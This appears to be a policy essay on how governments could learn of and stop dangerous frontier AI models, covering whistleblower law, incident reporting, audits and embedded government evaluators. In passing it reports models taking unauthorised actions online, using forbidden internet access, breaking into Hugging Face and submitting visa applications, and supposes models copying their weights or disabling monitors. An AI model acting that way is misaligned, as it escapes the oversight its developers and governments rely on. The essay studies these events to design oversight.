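The chance that officials learn of a hidden danger depends heavily on how many employees feel able to tell them. If 20 people know of the danger and each independently has a 5% chance of coming forward, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only four of them have whistleblower protection and the other 16 stay silent, the chance falls to 19%.

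SB 53's special protection is closer to the smaller group, since it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which is designed for reports of legal violations.

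If a qualifying employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share what comes through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the May sighting if someone on the team had considered it dangerous enough to report. But a quarterly briefing could have come as late as August, after the Hugging Face break-in.

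The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which weakens New York's otherwise stricter incident rule, because a 72-hour deadline means little if nobody can safely tell the state that the company missed it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for the same omission.

### Who checks the reports

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards and that audits must be mandatory and independent. New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes an Illinois bill that includes independent audits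 and a federal draft from June that would have required them twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require them once a year instead.

A yearly audit is too infrequent to serve as an alarm. In the faster case, it would give timely notice only 11% of the time, even if the auditor always found the danger. It mainly helps by making the company's other reports more truthful, since managers who expect an auditor to read the records have more reason to describe them accurately. The July bill also provided for continuous assessment of about five of the largest developers. The verifiers would have had to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

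The revised FRONTIER Act also sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor may mostly be checking whether the company followed its own plan, and a company with a poor plan could pass. The system would also take time to start. The July version gave the Under Secretary 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers, which is longer than the 150-day case.

A truthful report is useful only if its reader can judge it and someone has the power to act on it. In California, developers report to an agency better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, and in New York they report to the state's financial regulator. New York will fund its office by charging developers, which should help it hire staff. But neither state's reporting law lets the recipient halt a model, so the recipient would probably have to pass an urgent warning on to the federal government.

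In California, a warning in a developer's quarterly summary on internal use might not reach the federal government. The California Legislature expressly allowed officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but it did not mention the summaries, and it told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. If a danger shows up first in a summary, the Commerce Department may therefore be more likely to hear about it from New York.

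### Secrets and paperwork

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, since a thief could learn from a thorough report which employees can reach the weights, and a rival could learn which research is going well. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Delaney and colleagues would also put the material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, and they warn that a misbehaving model might read whatever a company publishes about its controls. These precautions are sensible, but each one leaves fewer outside experts who could spot a mistake.

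The burden on companies seems a weaker objection, at least to quarterly reports. The heaviest state duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic already publishes risk reports voluntarily. Under Delaney and colleagues' proposal, a company could reuse recent tests and largely repeat its last report if little had changed. Both states also let a developer meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials approve one.

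Incident reports could be a burden if the trigger is too sensitive. If 1% of 20,000 episodes like those under investigation in November were reportable, officials would receive 200 reports, each written in a hurry by engineers who might otherwise be investigating the cause. But if the trigger is death or serious injury, as it is in most of California's definition, officials may hear nothing until after the harm has occurred.

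Regular reports can partly meet this need. Delaney and colleagues want them to include even minor misbehaviour, so that officials can see a pattern before any single event looks serious. Urgent reports could then cover a short list of events, such as a model copying its weights to an outside computer or disabling its monitors, whether or not anyone is injured. New York's office could probably require much of this under its existing power to make rules, without a new state or federal law.

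## Government testers inside the companies

A company with a duty to report can report only what it already knows. A government tester with access to Anthropic's test records might have found the intrusions of early 2026 before the company thought to look for them.

### What outsiders can see, and when

In testing shortly before release, a developer gives outsiders access to a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, usually through a programming interface. The testers measure what the model can do and try to break its safeguards. They see the version the company plans to sell, and by then the company has probably set a launch date.

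Outside auditors examine the company more than the model. They read policies, interview staff and sample records to check whether the company's controls work as it says they do. An audit can cover internal models, but auditors come at intervals, often once a year, and may leave before the company builds its next model.

Embedded testing is testing by government evaluators who have standing access to a developer's unreleased models, staff and records, usually on its premises. These evaluators can test a model in the same set-up that employees use, with all its permissions, and test it again after engineers change it. If a monitoring tool raises an alarm, they can ask staff in person what caused it.

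| Form of testing | What outsiders see | When they see it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The version meant for customers | The last days or weeks before launch | Models that the company keeps for itself, and what staff use them for |
| Outside audit | Policies, controls and a sample of records | At intervals, often yearly | Changes between visits, and dangers that the controls don't address |
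| Embedded testing | Unreleased models, logs and the people who run them | Continuously, from before internal use if the law allows it | Whatever they lack permission to open or don't recognise |

In its June blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI concedes that testing at release may not show governments enough of how capabilities change over time. It proposes that private assessors certified by CAISSI also examine the largest developers periodically, including their most capable internal deployments and their progress towards AI that improves itself. These assessors would see much more than most auditors do, but still only periodically.

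### Testing by invitation

The American and British testing bodies work with developers by agreement. The American centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and later reached others with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the description of the later agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation, but the testing continued.

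Developers report some of this work in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities. Developers can fix the vulnerabilities that testers show them, and customers learn that someone other than the seller has checked the model. Government testers can also find behaviour that matters for a loss of control, as the institute did when it discovered that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online.

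But UK AISI ran the borrowed model in its own set-up, so its testers could not learn what Anthropic's internal agents were doing that week, or which of them could launch training runs. The closest American step towards embedding testers is Anthropic's promise, after the June dispute, to supply staff who would work alongside government testers, an arrangement that Anthropic can end.

### The September accord and its auditors

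On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. Because the accord covers training, oversight starts earlier than it would with a test at release. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

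The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board review by then too. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might use to judge the companies. The companies have no deadline for finishing the work.

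The accord also has the auditor report to the board, so officials depend on someone passing the news along. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed the dates, plans a separate channel. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Yet in November, according to ABC News, the administration had still not explained how it would check whether companies were complying with the accord.

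*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that companies can't pick lenient ones. Industry fees would pay for the work. Assignment is the useful part, because auditors have less reason to please a company that didn't choose them. The campaign groups whose September letter ARI published also want outsiders to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

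Massachusetts may act before Congress does. In July, the state's senators voted for a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version of the bill lacks this provision, and that the proposal will fail unless both chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027.

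### Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Only one of the three main federal bills, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would put the government's own testers inside companies. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill in November and a discussion draft on 2 December.

Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also require developers to keep to limits on capability growth or development resources, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that it could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be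 almost impossible to police from outside the company, since fully automated and ordinary research can lead to the same product. An evaluator inside the company could check who, if anyone, had approved a training run.

The draft also contains emergency powers, which Jacobs described, in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The word "immediate" could delay their use, because an evaluator might recognise a danger months before it becomes irreversible while lawyers argue that it isn't immediate yet. If officials had to wait until five days before that point, and the developer needed 10 days to comply, the order would come too late however early the evaluator had reported the danger.

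Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency powers would start almost at once. For well over a year, the Secretary could have the power to halt a model but lack the evaluators who would know when to use it. If the length of task that AI agents can manage kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold over those 18 months.

A practical reason for the delay is that CAISSI would need to hire evaluators. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people, about as many as the centre's whole budget seems to support. But CAISSI could staff the first two companies before hiring for the other three, and a developer could admit evaluators voluntarily in the meantime. Congress could also start the right of access early and leave the detailed standards for later.

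### Notice on day 3

In the invented example, the government needs 60 days to respond, half of them for assessment. It must therefore notice the danger by day 90 in the slower case, where the danger becomes irreversible on day 150, and by day 40 in the faster case, where it becomes irreversible on day 100.

Now suppose that evaluators work inside the company and spot the danger on day 3. They already know the model and have the tools to test it, so the assessment takes 10 days instead of 30. Deciding still takes 20 days and enforcement 10, which makes the response time 40 days. The deadlines for noticing move to:

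150 − 40 = day 110

100 − 40 = day 60

The table separates the effect of noticing early from that of assessing quickly.

| Government notices on | Response time | Developer has obeyed by | If irreversible on day 150 | If irreversible on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 120 (public release) | 60 days | Day 180 | 30 days late | 80 days late |
| Day 120 (public release) | 40 days | Day 160 | 10 days late | 60 days late |
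| Day 3 | 60 days | Day 63 | 87 days to spare | 37 days to spare |
| Day 3 | 40 days | Day 43 | 107 days to spare | 57 days to spare |

Early notice matters more than quicker assessment. A government that learns of the danger on day 3 is in time even with the slower assessment, while one that learns at release is too late in both cases even with the quicker one. Standing access also works better than periodic reports when a danger emerges later. If the danger first appears on day 30 and evaluators again need three days to spot it, the developer has obeyed by day 73. Reports every 90 days gave only an 11% chance of timely notice of that danger in the faster case.

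This arrangement also fails if progress becomes fast enough. If everything inside the company happened three and a half times as fast, the outcome would become irreversible on about day 43 instead of day 150, and notice on day 3 would be barely early enough. If a year's progress took six weeks, the outcome would become irreversible on about day 17, and evaluators would have to find the danger 23 days before internal use began. The SAFE AI Act's requirement to test before internal deployment would then be essential. Officials would also need to decide faster, because their deliberations take up half of the 40-day response and having a tester on the premises does not shorten them.

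Day 3 is a generous assumption because the evaluator would have to recognise the danger almost as soon as it arose, which older inspectorates have not always done.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended its programme of resident inspectors to every operating nuclear plant. These inspectors have offices on site, walk through the plant and read its records. They are probably the closest existing model for embedded testing.

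The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors for years while acid ate into the lid of its reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, to hold back the high-pressure water at that spot.

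The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors that kept clogging. They did not know that these could be signs of serious corrosion, so they did not fully describe them to colleagues elsewhere in the agency, some of whom might have understood. The NRC had also rated the plant's owner as a good performer, which gave its inspectors less reason to be suspicious.

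Specialists at headquarters came closer because cracked nozzles at another plant alarmed them in 2001. They asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency settled for a shutdown in mid-February. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when it agreed to that date. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had heavily influenced the delay.

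An AI evaluator could easily repeat the inspectors' mistake. A government tester sitting beside the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May 2026 might have dismissed it as another odd test fault, much as the inspectors dismissed the clogged monitors.

Davis-Besse, however, is famous because the inspectors failed. When a resident inspector notices a faulty valve and the operator replaces it, hardly anybody writes about it, so notorious cases make inspection look worse than it is. The episode is good evidence that on-site inspection can fail, but it is little help in estimating how often that happens.

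### Government staff at Lehman Brothers

After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent staff to monitor its rival Lehman Brothers on site every day. Lehman went bankrupt that September.

In this case the officials recognised the danger. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that the New York Fed had devised stress tests, based partly on what had happened to Bear Stearns, to see whether Lehman could survive a run by its lenders. Lehman failed them and a further New York Fed test with different assumptions, though it passed the tests it ran itself. Valukas found no sign that any agency required Lehman to act on the results.

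The New York Fed was lending to investment banks but had no legal authority to supervise Lehman. The SEC supervised the whole Lehman group through a programme that investment banks had joined voluntarily. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed that programme within weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy and said voluntary regulation does not work. The AI companies' current arrangements with CAISSI and the September accord are also voluntary.

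An order might not have saved Lehman. By the summer of 2008 the bank held a great deal of property that nobody would buy at the value it claimed, and forcing it to raise money might have frightened its lenders sooner. In Dahl's terms, its chance of survival might have been low with or without the order. The monitors would have been more useful a year or two earlier, when Lehman was still buying the property.

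Better evidence that examiners matter comes from 1983, when the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and few of its supervisory staff moved with it. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the lenders in that district with similar ones elsewhere. While examiners were scarce, the district's lenders took more risks, and more of them later failed. The comparison is persuasive because nothing the lenders had done caused the move. It suggests that examiners who visit regularly and have some power over a firm change its behaviour, even if examiners sometimes miss a disaster.

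### What makes an inspector worth having

An evaluator inside an AI company needs some authority of their own, or they can only write a memorandum about what they discover on day 3. At a minimum, they need the right to open any log, run any test and question any employee without first asking the company's lawyers. A law could also let evaluators suspend a model's riskiest permissions, such as access to the outside internet, for a few days while senior officials decide what to do. The suspension could lapse unless the Commerce Secretary confirmed it, so that a nervous evaluator could not halt a project for long. Even a short suspension would stop the danger from growing during part of the 20 days that the decision takes.

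Skill has an even larger effect. Suppose that a danger exists from the start and a capable evaluator has a 2% chance of recognising it on any given day. The chance of recognising it by day 60 is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

and by day 110 it is 89%. An evaluator who sees the same logs but has a tenth of that daily chance reaches only 11% by day 60 and 20% by day 110. Both have a desk and a badge, and a law that counted inspectors would treat them as equal.

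Specialists elsewhere can make up for some of what the person on site doesn't know, if they hear what that person has seen. The NRC's specialists worried about nozzles at Davis-Besse because of cracks at another plant, a connection no inspector at a single site could have made. Evaluators posted at several AI developers could make similar connections. If evaluators at OpenAI had understood the forbidden internet access in May, their colleagues at Anthropic could have started searching Anthropic's test records then, two months before OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to do so. This works only if evaluators pass on small oddities, because they will often have nothing more to report.

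An inspector who spends years inside a company may also come to see things its way. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why it had missed the coming financial crisis. One staff member told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job. This can happen without bribery, because the company's staff are friendly and know more than the inspector, and an inspector who keeps asking awkward questions becomes tiresome to work with. AI evaluators would face an additional temptation, because the company could offer them a much better-paid job.

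The usual remedy for capture is rotation. The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant, which would be a very long time at a frontier developer. But shorter postings leave less time to use what an evaluator has learned. If it takes six months to learn a company's systems, an evaluator spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning them, but only a tenth of a five-year posting. Overlapping the terms of two evaluators would help, since someone who knows the systems would always be working with someone who still finds them strange. If capture can begin in three weeks, though, rotation every two years is a weak defence by itself. Occasional visits by a separate team that has no friends at the company would probably be a better defence.

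Finally, someone with power has to listen to the evaluator. CAISI's difficulty in June seems to have been that no one did. The NRC has a procedure that could be worth copying. Employees who disagree with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion" and get a formal review and a written answer. For AI, the law could name the official who must answer an evaluator's warning and set a deadline of a few days. The official could still make the wrong decision, but could not later deny having been warned.

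### Trade secrets, spies and politics

Developers have reason to dislike this arrangement, because an evaluator who can read a company's training code learns secrets worth billions of dollars and might be rotated to its main rival next. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, but evaluators who moved between competitors would carry ideas with them even if they tried not to. A waiting period between postings would reduce the problem. So would keeping evaluators away from research that has no bearing on safety, though this would give companies a motive to describe awkward projects as irrelevant.

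OpenAI's blueprint proposes redactions in public safety documents to protect trade secrets and security. This is reasonable, but those concerns would be a poor reason to withhold the same facts from an evaluator, who may need the details of a training method to judge whether it teaches a model to hide its reasoning.

The security objection to government testers inside the companies is weaker than it first appears. Each new person with access to a model's weights is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and evaluators would be attractive targets because they see so much. But governments need access somewhere to test models thoroughly, and a government laboratory would need a second copy of the weights and a second set of defences. If evaluators work on the developer's own machines, the weights never have to leave the building. Evaluators also rarely need to be able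 to download the weights, so they could run tests through locked-down terminals that record everything they do.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Embedded evaluators would tell an administration about a model much earlier, when officials could pressure the company without customers noticing that a product was missing. Officials might press for changes to how a model answers political questions, or retaliate against a company that had refused a military contract. They might also want a dangerous capability for themselves. Misuse can also favour a company, if officials suppress a finding that would embarrass it.

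Separating the people who write the tests from those who judge the results would make both kinds of interference harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for giving both jobs to the director of the National Security Agency. It suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and cannot take developers' money. But they depend on Defense Department money, so they would be better protected against the companies than against the government. The Federation separately warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure, and prefers accredited private auditors partly for that reason.

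Private auditors would struggle to match a government evaluator's access to classified information, or to reach a minister within an afternoon. A law could keep government evaluators but limit them to a published list of dangers, and require a written finding before any order to stop work. It could also require that each finding go in confidence to committees in both chambers of Congress, where members of both parties would read it. To punish a company, an administration would then need an evaluator willing to sign a false finding. If it ignored a warning in order to protect a company, its opponents would already have seen that warning.

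## Whether information or political will is the tighter limit

A law can make it embarrassing to ignore an evaluator's warning, but it cannot make a president act on one. Reporting duties and embedded testers both rest on the assumption that a better-informed government would use its powers. Effective leverage leaves that question aside because it describes what a determined government could do. To bring the question back, let *w* be the chance that a government tries to prevent a danger, and *L* its effective leverage if it does try. The difference it makes, on average, is

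*w* × *L*

Suppose *w* is 0.5, but *L* is only 0.2 because the government rarely notices dangers in time, so their product is 0.10. Raising *L* by 0.1 increases the product to 0.15, while raising *w* by 0.1 increases it only to 0.12, so information is the tighter limit. If the two values were swapped, political will would be the tighter limit. Better information may also raise *w*. If it raised both by 0.1, the product would reach 0.18.

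### Officials cannot act on what they do not know

Officials can't decide to stop a model they don't know about. Events in 2026 suggest that when they learn of a specific danger, they often act, even if they dislike regulation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". Yet the same administration took Anthropic's models offline within about a day of a phone call, and asked developers to pause cryptography research after they reported unexpected progress. VandeHei adds that the NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. A more cautious government would presumably also act on such information.

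Specific information also puts political pressure on ministers to act. A minister can safely ignore general talk about AI risk, but a dated memo from the government's own testers describing what a named model did would come up at the inquiry if something later went wrong. On this view, governments seem to lack will mainly because nobody has given them anything definite to act on.

But by September officials had plenty of general information, and it did not persuade the president. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay warning that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Two days later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*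 (2026). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question doesn't answer the warning, but it is a reason to want the warning to come from people with no commercial interest, such as government testers.

A clear test would be a case in which government testers find a model evading control inside a company. If officials stopped it within days, the argument that information is the tighter limit would look strong. The cryptography episode is the closest case so far, but it is not very similar. Codebreaking is the NSA's own work, and officials were worried about what people might do with the models' discoveries, not about the models escaping control.

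### Why an informed government might hold back

Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most often. He told CBS in November that he opposed rules that would leave America in "a deep second position", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also claimed that China had no restrictions of its own, but China has binding rules for public AI services. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control when the two leaders met in Shenzhen later that month. But American inspectors can't verify a speech, and the United States has a real incentive to keep going. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimates have it, a three-month halt could use up the whole American lead, and officials would have to accept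 that likely loss to guard against a danger that might not materialize.

A halt would also cost money. Stocks slipped on the morning of the "hoax" post because investors feared that companies would build fewer data centres. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the American economy as increasingly dependent on AI.

The government also depends on the developers more directly. In December it was warning the country about weak encryption because of flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models had found (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). An agency that stopped those models would lose a good way to find the next flaw before an adversary does. The government can more easily do without a single supplier. When Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's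 models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the agencies could turn to its rivals. They would not have that option if the government halted all frontier developers.

Companies can also weaken a rule before it is adopted. The R Street Institute reports that the review period in Executive Order 14409 shrank from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders complained that a longer one would hold America back against China.

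### A decision that takes 100 days

Hesitation can defeat even very good information. In the invented example, embedded testers notice a danger on day 3 and assess it in 10 days, and the developer takes 10 days to obey an order. With 20 days for the decision, the whole response takes 40. Now suppose that the Commerce Department wants to stop the model, the Treasury worries about the markets and the Pentagon worries about China, so that the decision takes 100 days:

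10 + 100 + 10 = 120 days

In the faster case, the outcome becomes irreversible on day 100, so this is too long even if the testers notice the danger on day 0. The table compares well-informed governments with ones that learn of the danger at public release and need 30 days to assess it.

| Government notices on | Time to decide | Developer has obeyed by | If irreversible on day 150 | If irreversible on day 100 |
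|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 20 days | Day 43 | 107 days to spare | 57 days to spare |
| Day 3 | 100 days | Day 123 | 27 days to spare | 23 days late |
| Day 120 (public release) | 1 day | Day 161 | 11 days late | 61 days late |
| Day 120 (public release) | 100 days | Day 260 | 110 days late | 160 days late |

An indecisive government that learns early fails in only one of the two cases, because its officials have time to argue. A decisive government that learns late fails in both. In the faster case, officials have 77 days to decide if testers notice on day 3, but only 15 if they rely on a quarterly report that arrives on day 45 and takes 30 days to assess.

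Government decision times vary widely. The June order took about a day, but ABC News notes that Trump took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own after revoking President Biden's. The comparison is loose, because writing a national policy is a bigger job than stopping one model. Still, if Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, a government that needed 16 months to agree on a response would finish at least four months too late.

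### The soft point of no return

Some writers on AI risk distinguish two points of no return. At the hard one, AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. At the soft one, people could still switch them off but no longer have the will to, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or people's private lives. The soft point could well come first.

OpenAI faced a very small version of this problem in August 2025. It withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and users attached to the old model complained so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers. The complaints only delayed the withdrawal, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT the following February. A minister who wanted to withdraw a system that ran payments and hospital records would face much stronger resistance.

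A government that has passed the soft point still has nominal leverage. It even has effective leverage, since an order would work if somebody gave it. What has fallen towards zero is *w*. One way to see how this could happen is to suppose that officials order a halt only if

*q* × *H* > *C*

where *q* is the probability they give to a disaster, *H* is the cost of the disaster and *C* is the cost of the halt. While a halt costs 1% as much as the disaster, anything above a 1% chance is enough to justify it. If the economy comes to rely on AI so heavily that a halt costs 40% as much, officials must think the disaster at least 40% likely. Testers who can honestly report only one chance in five would have persuaded them earlier, but not any more. (If the disaster is human extinction, *H* should be large enough to swamp any cost. Politicians may nonetheless give more weight to losses that will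 arrive before the next election.) Dependence therefore makes information less useful, by raising the amount of evidence that officials require.

At present, a loss of political will does not seem to be a point of "no return", because people who are indifferent to AI this year might demand a shutdown after a bad accident. But will could disappear permanently if the ministers, journalists and campaigners who might revive it all came to depend on the same AI systems for their income or information, much as in Kokotajlo's example of AI persuasion. Nobody could identify with confidence when this had happened, and a government that claimed it had would have an excuse for doing nothing.

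If officials received a specific, well-founded warning from their own staff and then argued about it for months, that would be evidence that political will is the tighter limit. Another sign, slower to appear, would be governments taking longer to withdraw faulty models as more of the economy used them.

### When the power to stop a model is itself a danger

Other critics fear government inaction less than what a government might do with more knowledge and stronger powers. The R Street Institute treats the June order as an example of misuse because it applied to a company already in dispute with the administration. The institute adds that any future administration can now use the same tool against a company it finds inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

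Favouritism could also help companies. Heath notes that Executive Order 14409 does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a new model, or limit how long their access may remain exclusive. A few well-connected companies could hold the best models indefinitely, with the White House helping to choose who else gets them. VandeHei says the NSA's private dealings with developers are in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". If a model were far better than anything the public could use, a government that controlled access to it might also use it against domestic opponents.

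Officials often have occasion to punish an opponent but rarely face a genuine emergency. Suppose that over ten years, a government with the power to stop models faces one real danger and 20 occasions when the administration would like to hurt a company. If officials used the power against half of the real dangers and on a tenth of the tempting occasions, they would on average use it properly 0.5 times and abuse it twice. Preventing one catastrophe could easily outweigh the harm of two unfair orders, but that is harder to argue if one of them lets a ruling party entrench itself permanently.

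Fear that a power will be misused can also slow its proper use. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sees the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. If the court took 60 days, the response in the invented example would take 10 + 20 + 60 + 10 = 100 days, and in the faster case notice on day 3 would be three days too late. Judges can move faster in an emergency. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's limits on state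 law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Refusing to grant new powers would leave the old ones in place, and the June order relied on a 2018 law. The argument therefore supports putting limits on powers more than it supports giving governments fewer of them. Out of Control's newsletter article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes licensing AI models but argues that unexplained orders are worse, and it calls for Congress to set clear standards and transparent procedures. A law could also let an order take effect immediately and require a court to review it within days, which would protect companies without delaying the response.

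If the administration keeps issuing orders against companies it has quarrelled with while leaving similar models alone, fears that officials misuse their powers will look justified. The evidence is mixed so far. Officials left GPT-5.5 alone in June, but then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was not an opponent of light regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to the industry's main campaign network.

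### What the president said in the autumn

Trump's own statements changed several times within ten weeks. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September that he had rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the Treasury secretary among its members. By 9 November Trump was saying that he did not "mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats.

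Ten days later, in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The second wording would leave more room for an American law.

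The most obvious event between Trump's "hoax" post and his openness to guardrails was the election in which his party lost both houses of Congress, which suggests politics moved him more than evidence did. But his words are a poor guide to what his government was willing to do. When he posted about the hoax, his officials had been talking privately with developers about encryption since the summer. Days before he spoke in Shenzhen against regulation, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The administration has shown considerable will to act where it sees hacking, espionage or an advantage for China. It has done much less about AI systems escaping human control, and no known case has tested whether better information would change that.

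### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses on 3 November. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, and predicted that a strong law on frontier AI would pass in early 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 senators Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could still veto the law, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 11 more senators and 29 more representatives than in Hashim's best case. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because AI companies have begun to soften their opposition.

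Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the poll asked about the two together, it does not distinguish people worried about a loss of control from those who disliked a building site nearby. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology, while Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but these measures would not stop a company from running a dangerous model in another state.

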